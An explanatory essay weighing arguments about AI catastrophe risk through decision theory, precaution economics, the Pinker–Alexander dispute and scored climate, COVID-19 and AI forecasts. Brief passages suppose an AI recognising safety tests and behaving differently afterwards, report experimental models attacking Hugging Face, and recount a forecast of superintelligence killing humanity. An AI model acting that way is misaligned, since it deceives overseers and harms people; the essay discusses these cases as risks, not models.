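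The blog Astral Codex Ten uses climate change more narrowly, to test whether an argument is valid. The economist Daron Acemoglu had listed harms AI was already causing and concluded that people should stop worrying about evil superintelligence. The blog's post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* parodies this reasoning by arguing that because climate change is contributing to hurricanes and wildfires now, nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. The inference is invalid for AI for the same reason it is invalid for the climate. This doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but it refutes what Young calls "perhaps the strongest objection" to the prophets, that AI's genuine risks are to civil rights and policymakers should attend to those instead of "sci-fi fantasies". Police misuse of AI could be as serious as Young thinks without making loss of control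 any less likely.

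## What decision theory says about repeated alarms and precaution

The critics claim that a run of false alarms should lower trust in the next alarm, and that precaution against AI would cost more than the harm it prevents. A reader can check the reasoning behind both claims before looking up any forecast or death toll. Decision theory has a formula for each, though people disagree about the numbers that go into them.

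### How much past false alarms should count

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Applied to an alarm, it is:

P(real | alarm) = P(real) × P(alarm | real) ÷ P(alarm)

P(real) is the prior, the probability before anyone raises the alarm that the danger is real. P(alarm) is the probability of hearing an alarm, true or false.

Suppose a suspected danger has a 1% prior probability of being real, and experts always raise the alarm about real dangers but also about 10% of unreal ones. Out of 1,000 suspected dangers, the 10 real ones produce 10 alarms and the 990 unreal ones produce 99. So the probability that an alarm is correct is 10 in 109, or about 9%. If experts raise the alarm about half of the unreal dangers, there are 495 false alarms and that probability drops to 10 in 505, or about 2%.

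So critics are right that a forecaster with a bad record should lose most of his influence. But an alarm never lowers the probability below the initial 1%. If experts raised the alarm about all 1,000 dangers, their warnings would give no information, and a listener would keep the 1% prior. Showing that someone is an alarmist gives us reason to disregard his warning, but it doesn't show that the danger is absent, and a 1% chance that everyone dies would be high.

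Critics can reply that the failed warnings should also lower the prior. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued along these lines in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, recalling decades of dread about overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war before turning to newer fears about robots. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to quantify this argument. It estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2) if the event has happened s times in n trials. After nine warnings and no disaster, the rule gives 1/11, or about 9%. After 99, it gives about 1%. But the rule treats all the warnings as trials of the same kind, and a forecast of famine has little in common with a forecast about software.

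The probability that a danger is real also depends on whether the people raising the alarm reached their views independently. In the example with 10% false alarms, a second, independent group of experts with the same record would be fooled by about 1 of the 10 unreal dangers that fooled the first group. If both groups raise the alarm, the probability is therefore about 50%. If the second group merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 9%.

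Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the worry about AI did not come from companies with something to sell. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This is good evidence against a corporate plot but weaker evidence that the researchers reached their views independently, since academics and company researchers read the same papers and often trained in the same departments.

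Track records matter most when nobody can examine the danger directly. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) recounts that they did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety, and could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. They did not need to consider earlier false alarms about explosives. No such calculation exists for AI, so both sides argue about who has been wrong before.

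### Why the record cannot contain an extinction

Imagine 1,000 civilisations, each of which hears ten alarms about its own extinction. Each alarm has a 10% chance of being correct, and a correct one is fatal. About 349 civilisations survive all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Historians in all 349 would find that all ten alarms were false, just as they would if the dangers had been imaginary.

Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some treat survival as ordinary evidence, which in this example would favour the harmless world by about three to one. Others give it no weight, because nobody could have observed anything else. On either view, the danger could still be serious even if every past alarm was false.

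This argument is easy to abuse, because it can be used to defend any prediction of extinction against any amount of historical evidence. It applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. Many people would survive to record a pandemic that killed millions or an AI failure that killed thousands. If the dangers of AI vary in severity, the frequency of smaller accidents is evidence about the risk of larger ones, and a long period of heavy use without serious accidents should reassure people.

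### When precaution pays

A precaution is worth taking if

chance of harm × share of it removed × loss > cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, a little below the figure US agencies use, the loss would be $100 trillion. If a system of audits costs $2 billion a year and cuts that chance by a tenth, it prevents an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.1 × $100 trillion, or $10 billion a year, which is five times its cost. A halt to frontier development might cut the chance by four-fifths, preventing an expected loss of $80 billion a year. If the halt costs $500 billion a year in lost growth and medicine, its cost far exceeds its expected benefit.

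The same formula gives the probability at which each measure breaks even. The audits break even at 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000, and the halt at about 0.6%, or 1 in 160. Two people who both think disaster is unlikely could therefore agree about the audits but disagree about the halt. A sound argument against banning superintelligence may not apply to audits, and showing that audits are worthwhile does not justify a ban.

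The share of the danger removed is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is right for a world of about eight billion people, but nobody has measured how much a research institute would reduce the risk. If the true reduction is a millionth of a percentage point, the expected saving is about 80 lives. Until recently Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI, and he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he did not know how worried he should be.

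The share can also be negative. A halt in America would increase the danger if it let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Trump has roughly this fear about China.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticizes how the extinction argument treats exposure and hazard. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the hazard, times what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable the exposed thing is. The extinction argument counts every human life until the sun burns out as exposed, but it identifies the hazard only as "AI", a word people use for many different systems. Multiplying a huge number by a vague one does not produce a useful estimate. The remedy is to specify the hazard, as the July FRONTIER Act does when it lists weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control.

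### Waiting, irreversible harm and options

The simple rule leaves out the value of waiting for information. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real, would do $1.5 trillion of damage if it were, and is entirely preventable for $100 billion. Acting now gains $50 billion on average, which is the expected damage of $150 billion minus the cost of prevention. But if a year of research would show whether the danger is real, society could wait and pay only if it was. The average gain is then 0.1 × ($1,500 billion − $100 billion), or $140 billion.

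This assumes that the damage cannot happen before the answer arrives. Let q be the chance that a real danger does irreversible harm before then. Waiting then gains only $140 billion × (1 − q), and acting at once is better when q exceeds about 64%. A larger irreversible loss lowers this threshold. If the damage would be ten times as large, acting at once is better when q exceeds about 6%.

Some researchers put q close to 1. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If he is right that the answers will come too late, waiting for proof has almost no value. But a precaution would still have to work before the answers are in, and people who do not yet understand a danger may choose the wrong one.

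A cheaper course is to pay for the ability to act later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends this when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is. He calls it buying an "option", after the financial contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell later at a fixed price. In the example, if q is 50%, waiting gains $70 billion. If regulators spend $5 billion on monitoring and shutdown equipment that cuts q to 5%, the gain rises to $128 billion after subtracting that expense. The Lieu and Moran bill would create this kind of option by making developers keep the technical means to suspend their systems.

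Precautions can also do irreversible harm. A child does not get back a lost year of school, and a research team that disperses during a ban may never reassemble. This is a reason to prefer a suspension that expires over a permanent prohibition, unless the danger is already clear.

### Sunstein on the precautionary principle

The argument so far does not depend on the precautionary principle, although critics of AI rules often equate the rules with the principle. The principle's mild form, that we should not wait for full proof before acting, already follows from the calculations above, since a 0.1% chance of harm was enough to justify an audit.

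The strong form of the precautionary principle goes much further. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk, and it requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this version because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including inaction, so a principle that forbids risk forbids every option. If an AI model could help design either a vaccine or a pathogen, the strong principle would forbid both releasing it, because someone might make the pathogen, and withholding it, because people might die without the vaccine. People who think the principle gives clear guidance have usually considered only one of these dangers.

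Sunstein's objection leaves room for some precautions. In *Paralyzing Principle*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster", and gives terrorism as an example. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) develops this into a narrower rule that favours precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three grounds for the rule. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And some decisions involve uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

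Maximin, a cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It gives a clear answer about AI only if catastrophe could result from regulating or from not regulating, but not from both. Roger Bate's fear that emergency powers adopted to prevent a disaster will become permanent is also a fear of irreversible catastrophe. A conservative who thinks a world regulator for AI could become a tyranny can use Sunstein's narrower principle to argue against creating one. Choosing a policy then requires comparing how likely the two catastrophes are, and maximin ignores probabilities. The narrower principle is therefore most useful for measures that reduce one danger without creating a comparable one, such as testing models before release.

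### Weitzman, Nordhaus and extreme outcomes

Climate economists have had a more mathematical version of this dispute. Scientists cannot say exactly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and the data do not rule out extreme warming. Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this uncertainty produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster falls slowly as the disaster gets larger.

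Suppose, as a simplified example, that the probability of a loss greater than x units is 1/x, for any x of at least 1. Doubling x halves that probability, so losses between 1 and 2 units add about 0.7 units to the expected loss, as do losses between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on without end. The expected loss is therefore infinite. Weitzman's proof uses the value of consumption instead of raw losses. As people approach having nothing, the harm from each further loss grows without limit. He concluded that fat tails can easily outweigh discounting, the practice of giving future losses less weight than present ones. An economic analysis that ignores the tail may therefore miss most of the expected harm.

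William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the infinite result requires fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. The example supports him. If the probability of a loss greater than x is 1/x², the tail is still fat but the expected loss is only 2 units. If the probability stays at 1/x but no loss can exceed a million units, the expected loss is about 15. The free-market blog MasterResource welcomed the reply for showing, correctly, that fat tails do not by themselves break cost-benefit analysis. Much of Weitzman's advice still holds, though, because an expected loss of 15 units is a lot to ignore when the typical loss is 1 or 2.

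Weitzman's and Nordhaus's arguments both apply to AI, but less fully than to climate change. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, covers climate sensitivity, natural disasters and infectious disease. Researchers can try to estimate the shape of those tails from past records, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. Weitzman's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat an improbable AI catastrophe as impossible, but it can't be used to estimate the probability. Nordhaus's limit on exposure also helps less when everyone could die.

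### Climate change, COVID-19 and AI compared

Climate change, the pandemic and AI differ on most of the features that go into these calculations.

| Feature | Climate change | COVID-19 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes: greenhouse gases trap heat, though the amount of warming is uncertain | Yes: infection passes between people, though early estimates of how deadly it was varied widely | In part: the routes to cyberattack are familiar, but no agreed account links loss of control to extinction |
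| Measurable trend | Temperature and carbon dioxide, over many decades | Infections, hospital admissions and deaths, within weeks | Capabilities and computing power, but no agreed measure of danger |
| Speed | Decades | Days to weeks | Disputed: from hours for one incident to decades for social change |
| Reversibility | Very slow: much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Deaths are permanent, but outbreaks recede and officials can lift restrictions | Most incidents are repairable, extinction and permanent loss of control are not |
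| Actors to be bound | Almost every country, business and household | Almost everyone, for a time | A few leading developers, and more as the technology spreads |
| Adapts to countermeasures | No, although polluters may evade rules | Yes, through mutation | Yes: attackers can change tactics, and a capable model might learn to evade tests |

The number of actors mostly affects the cost of precaution. An AI rule could cost less than a lockdown or a carbon tax because it would need to bind only a few leading developers. This advantage shrinks if cheaper computing lets many more developers build dangerous models, or if rival countries refuse to join.

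The value of waiting depends on how fast the harm grows and whether it can be reversed. With climate change, governments can set a policy, measure the result and adjust the policy, although the warming they have already allowed will persist. Early in the pandemic, a two-week delay could mean several times as many infections, but the worst case was far short of extinction. In the most feared AI scenarios, harm spreads as fast as it did in the pandemic and is more permanent than the harm from climate change. Less extreme AI dangers, such as fraud or attacks on hospitals, leave time to learn and repair the damage.

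Any precaution removes a smaller share of the harm when the hazard can adapt to it. In this respect, the pandemic is a better comparison for AI than climate change is, because a virus can mutate to evade a vaccine, while carbon dioxide does not respond to being measured. But a virus has no information about the people making the vaccine. An AI system that could recognise a safety test might behave well during it and differently afterwards, so passing the test would be weaker evidence of safety than a thermometer reading is of temperature.

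The lack of a mechanism supports the critics. Without an equation like the one that links carbon dioxide to warming, nobody should be very confident in a particular probability of extinction, whether 50% or zero.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument for expecting AI's effects to arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label does not mean that AI will be unimportant. They also reject the idea, common to utopian and dystopian forecasts, that AI is something like a separate species.

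They separate the invention of a method from its development into products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses the big gap between models and products and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to retrain staff, settle who is liable and change its routines. If AI spreads at the pace of such changes, society gets many chances to notice and correct problems. In the terms used above, that would mean q is low and waiting is valuable.

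Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim and to rely on resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source. Patching the software that runs a power grid helps against a rogue model, a criminal gang and a hostile state. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Allowing only a few organisations to control powerful models, for example, leaves society dependent on them. This is a stronger objection than high cost, because it means that a precaution could increase the danger.

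A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. It also does not obviously count against audits or incident reporting, which reduce uncertainty.

The essay's critics mainly dispute its inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are slow. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she thinks it does not follow from gradual early effects that AI resembles past technologies. She allows that their policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

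Slow diffusion also doesn't protect against harms that don't depend on diffusion. OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face before any customer had adopted them. If the worst danger comes from systems inside a laboratory, how quickly hospitals buy software doesn't affect that danger. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience works against such attacks too, which is true as long as the attackers don't get ahead of the defenders.

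That depends on how fast AI can improve itself. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Dan Williams (2026) divides the opposing view into three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He notes that each prediction combines a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. A sceptic can accept that AI is heading towards automated research and still doubt that the rest will follow within a few years. Williams also warns against dismissing these predictions as charlatanism, since some people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously.

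### Pinker's case against the doom scenarios

Steven Pinker also concludes that drastic precaution is a mistake, but he relies more on a view of intelligence than on how technologies spread. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", though he grants in the subtitle that the dangers of AI are real. He describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On this view, a machine cannot become omniscient by thinking alone, so it would have to run experiments, many of them slow and visible.

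Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied in October that his case needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and later models will be more intelligent still. He sees no compelling reason for progress to stop just short of the human level. He also applied the test of track records to Pinker, who said in 2023 of the AI of the time, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander's argument is stronger here, because models have since overcome the failures that Pinker and others pointed to. But greater ability does not by itself give a machine a reason to harm anyone, so his argument establishes only one of the premises needed to predict catastrophe.

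Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at length in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, a superintelligent AI covers the land with factories, then releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and hunts the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which he compares with the betting odds on a presidential nomination.

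According to Robbins's satirical account of the quarrel, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), he dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". The complaint is fair insofar as these figures, unlike the chance of a house fire, do not come from counting past cases. But refusing to estimate the risk does not make it zero. Anyone who opposes a precaution is assuming that the risk falls below some threshold, which for audits in the invented example was 1 in 5,000 a year. A critic can reject Alexander's odds as far too high and still put the risk well above that threshold.

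Robbins also reports that Pinker regards the machines' dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. That dependence is a real obstacle for a system trying to get rid of people today. In her summary, Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves. The dependence therefore protects people only as long as they control the factories and power stations, which is a reason for rules about what AI may run.

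Pinker also argues that alarm itself does harm. *Enlightenment Now* cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which a majority of respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that the grim future meant "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the passage and calls his phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading. The survey finding is a correlation, and people who already felt hopeless may have been more likely to believe in collapse. But if warnings do make people give up, the decision to issue one should take that harm into account, along with the trust lost through each false alarm.

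The two men are closer on policy than their tone suggests. By Robbins's account, both want regulation, and Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies liable for harm. They disagree mainly about drastic measures such as limits on computing power. These are also the measures whose value depends most on the probability that neither man can measure.

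## Forecasts checked against what happened

Researchers have checked a good part of other scientists' forecasts, whereas critics who say that past predictions failed mostly quote politicians and campaigners. Checking a forecast requires a date, a measured quantity, and the conditions the forecaster attached. Most disputes are about the conditions. If a doctor tells a smoker that he will be dead by 70 unless he quits, and he quits and lives to 90, his survival neither refutes nor confirms her prediction.

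### Warming projections since 1970

How far the world warms depends on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, which is a matter of physics, and on how much of them people emit, which depends mostly on economics and politics. A warming projection can be wrong about either.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested for both kinds of error. They collected 17 projections. These came from the early papers, from 1970 onwards, that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, and from the main projections in the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. They compared each projection with five temperature records, from its year of publication to 2017, or to its own end date if sooner. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the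 gap between projected and observed warming included zero.

Ten of the 17 forecasts passed. Of the seven that failed, four predicted temperatures that were too high and three predicted temperatures that were too low, so the scientists who were wrong did not consistently err towards alarm.

The second test allows for wrong guesses about emissions. It uses forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre:

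implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. A model with the right physics passes this test even if people emitted less than its builder expected. Fourteen of the 17 passed.

The best-known projection shows how the correction works. James Hansen of NASA presented three scenarios to Congress in 1988. The one he considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so with the right forcing the overestimate shrinks to about 21%, which is within the uncertainty. Much of the excess forcing came from methane and from halocarbons, a family of gases that includes the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments had agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, and those cuts explain part of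 Hansen's overestimate.

Sceptics can fairly object to this correction, because a government deciding how high to build a sea wall wants to know how warm it will get, not how warm it would have got with different emissions. Most of the older projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Even uncorrected, though, the projections had an average skill score of 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no warming. For example, if the world warmed by 0.20°C in a decade, a projection of 0.26°C would score 0.7 (1 − 0.06/0.20). Predicting warming in the 1970s was also bolder than it now looks, because people then thought that the world had been cooling for decades.

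Hausfather and colleagues checked forecasts of the average temperature at the earth's surface, not of crop failures, floods or deaths. Oren Cass accepts the physics but doubts the chain of causes said to lead from warming to catastrophe, so he could accept every figure in their paper without changing his mind.

Some critics suspect that financial interests bias climate scientists' findings. Exxon's scientists are a useful check on that suspicion because their employer sold oil. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers and found 16 projections that they could score by the same method. Ten were consistent with later temperatures, two were too warm and four were too cool. With the correction for forcing, 12 of the 16 were consistent. The average projection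 was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as that of academic and government scientists.

Supran and colleagues summarise the result as 63 to 83% accurate, depending on how they count the projections. Ten of the 16 projections succeeded, which is 63%. If each graph or table counts once, however many emissions scenarios it contains, ten of 12 succeeded, which is 83%.

Exxon's record is not entirely independent of the academic one. Four of the 16 projections came from outside the company, and its scientists built most of their own models with academic co-authors. Supran and Oreskes have also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. But the documents are public and the method is standard, so a sceptic can repeat the calculations. Exxon's own scientists did not think the warming was exaggerated, whatever the company was telling the public.

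### Arctic ice and other failed climate predictions

Al Gore's forecast of an ice-free Arctic, which Toby Young cites in The Spectator Australia, did fail, although Gore hedged more than Young suggests. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, Gore said that some models gave a 75% chance that the polar ice cap would disappear completely during some summer months within five to seven years. He attributed the figure to Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who told reporters he did not know where it had come from. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. In September 2016, near the end of Gore's window, about 4 million remained.

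Like Gore, the Cambridge ocean physicist Peter Wadhams overestimated how fast the ice would disappear. He expected the summer ice to collapse by 2015 or 2016. The mainstream models underestimated the loss. Stroeve and colleagues reported in 2007 that September ice had shrunk by 7.8% per decade since 1953, while the average model showed only 2.5%.

The IPCC also made a famous mistake when it said in its 2007 report that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. It took the date from a campaign group's publication and withdrew the statement in 2010. This is better evidence for the critics than anything Gore said, because catching such errors is the IPCC's job. But the date didn't come from a climate model, so the mistake doesn't count against the models.

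The line that Trump mocked, "We'll all be dead in twelve years", began as scientists' deadline for meeting a climate target. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. A few months later Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, said that the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change.

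### The dispute over RCP8.5

The critics' best climate example is the use of RCP8.5 in the scientific literature. In this emissions scenario, forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 and the world warms by more than 4°C. Hausfather and colleagues describe it as the "high-emissions extreme" of a range, but for years many studies of climate damage, and the news stories about them, treated it as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing more.

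Hausfather himself objected to this in a 2020 commentary in *Nature* with Glen Peters, another climate researcher. They wrote that the scenario requires coal use to rise roughly fivefold by the end of the century, while existing policies were leading to about 3°C of warming. Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, a closer match than any other standard scenario. Both statements can be true, because the scenarios differ little in their first decades and a good match up to 2020 is therefore weak evidence about 2100. In 2021 the IPCC also judged such a high path unlikely.

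The reason the extreme scenario became unlikely is less clear. Solar and wind power got much cheaper, partly because governments subsidised them. That explanation would make the scenario a reasonable warning that people acted on. But the energy researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that its coal assumptions were unrealistic from the start. If they are right, climate policy deserves less credit.

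Weitzman's argument about fat tails is still a reason to study the extreme case closely. The mistake was to present results from that case as what would probably happen, and people who write about AI can make the same mistake just as easily.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the new coronavirus. The team estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and nobody changed their behaviour. In the same report, the team called that situation unlikely.

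A simple calculation roughly reproduces the British figure. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, which in their model meant that 81% of the population would eventually catch the virus. They estimated that about 0.9% of infected people would die. In a population of 66 million, that gives 66 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 480,000 deaths. The full model, which also accounted for people's ages and households, gave a slightly higher figure. That figure excluded the additional deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of beds.

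By May 2023, when the World Health Organization ended the global emergency, death certificates in the United Kingdom had mentioned COVID-19 more than 220,000 times, and the United States had recorded about 1.1 million deaths. The difference between these totals and Report 9's figures combines any errors in the model with the effects of behaviour changes, lockdowns and the vaccines that arrived within a year, so it can't show how much the report exaggerated, although critics often use it that way. (Estimating how many lives the lockdowns saved takes other methods.) Defenders of the report should be just as careful with its figure of 1.1 to 1.2 million American deaths under moderate measures, such as isolating the sick and shielding the old. The real total came close to that by coincidence, since it built up over three years, with new variants and vaccines that the scenario did not include.

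Later estimates of the death rate fell on either side of the 0.9% that Imperial had assumed. In a later review, Imperial estimated that 1.15% of infections in rich countries were fatal. John Ioannidis of Stanford, a prominent critic of lockdowns, estimated 0.57% in the hardest-hit places he studied. With his figure, the estimate for Britain falls to about 320,000 deaths. The assumption about spread seems to have been too low. Rice and colleagues reran the model in a 2020 *British Medical Journal* paper and found that it would have forecast the first wave well if it had assumed that each infected person infected about 3.5 others at the start.

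Other checks went worse for the model. Edeling and colleagues (2021) varied inputs to the model, which had 940, and found that 19 of them drove most of the results. They also found that the output could magnify uncertainty in the inputs by up to 300%, and that the model fitted the observed deaths poorly. In April 2020, researchers mainly from Uppsala University applied a similar model to Sweden and predicted a median of 96,000 deaths under the policy the country was following, which included no general lockdown. Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 by the end of July. A change in government policy can't explain that error, so the Swedish forecast is a better example for critics of lockdowns than the 510,000. Swedes did choose to stay at home more, however, and a model that underestimates voluntary caution will overestimate deaths in the absence of legal orders.

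Forecasts a few weeks ahead are easier to score, since conditions have less time to change. Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Two-thirds of the 27 models did better than a naive forecast that the latest numbers would continue, and a combination of all the models was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as those one week ahead. Forecasts of infections were poorer and failed when people most needed them. Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that when cases were rising rapidly in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

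Some prominent forecasts were too reassuring, and a test that counts only excessive alarm would miss them. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, whose projections the White House used, forecast about 60,000 American deaths by early August, but more than 150,000 people had died by then. The day Report 9 came out, Richard Epstein, a legal scholar at the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution, published an estimate of 500 American deaths, which he later corrected to 5,000.

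Epidemiologists have a harder job than climate modellers because people react to an epidemic, and sometimes to the forecast itself. Carbon dioxide traps the same amount of heat however people react to it. AI resembles an epidemic in this respect, since a company that believes a warning can change what it builds.

### Forecasts of AI capabilities

For most of the field's history, AI researchers expected progress to come faster than it did. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both, along with a 1958 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which did not happen until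 1997. The archive collects only failed predictions, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also records successes, but only one of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026 was correct. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. Hinton and Amodei are two of the most prominent people now warning about AI, and these misses are a reason to doubt their predictions, at least the ones with dates. However, the site selects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, and people who want attention have reason to make dramatic ones.

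The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides a better sample, because it put a fixed set of questions about the future to 169 participants. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and climate technology to progress faster than it did. For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed 0.01 million.

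AI researchers also underestimated how fast AI would progress, especially in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes a 2023 survey in which researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of expert surveys, reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

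Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares such forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the company heads expected in six months took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had reason to favor this conclusion, but he also reports his own misses, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

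| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts), both in 2022 | Reached in July 2025 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2050 (AI researchers in 2023) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
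| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025 (the scenario *AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| AI has large effects on total employment and economic output | Not by 2026 (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread test scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same few points every year will predict scores that are too low.

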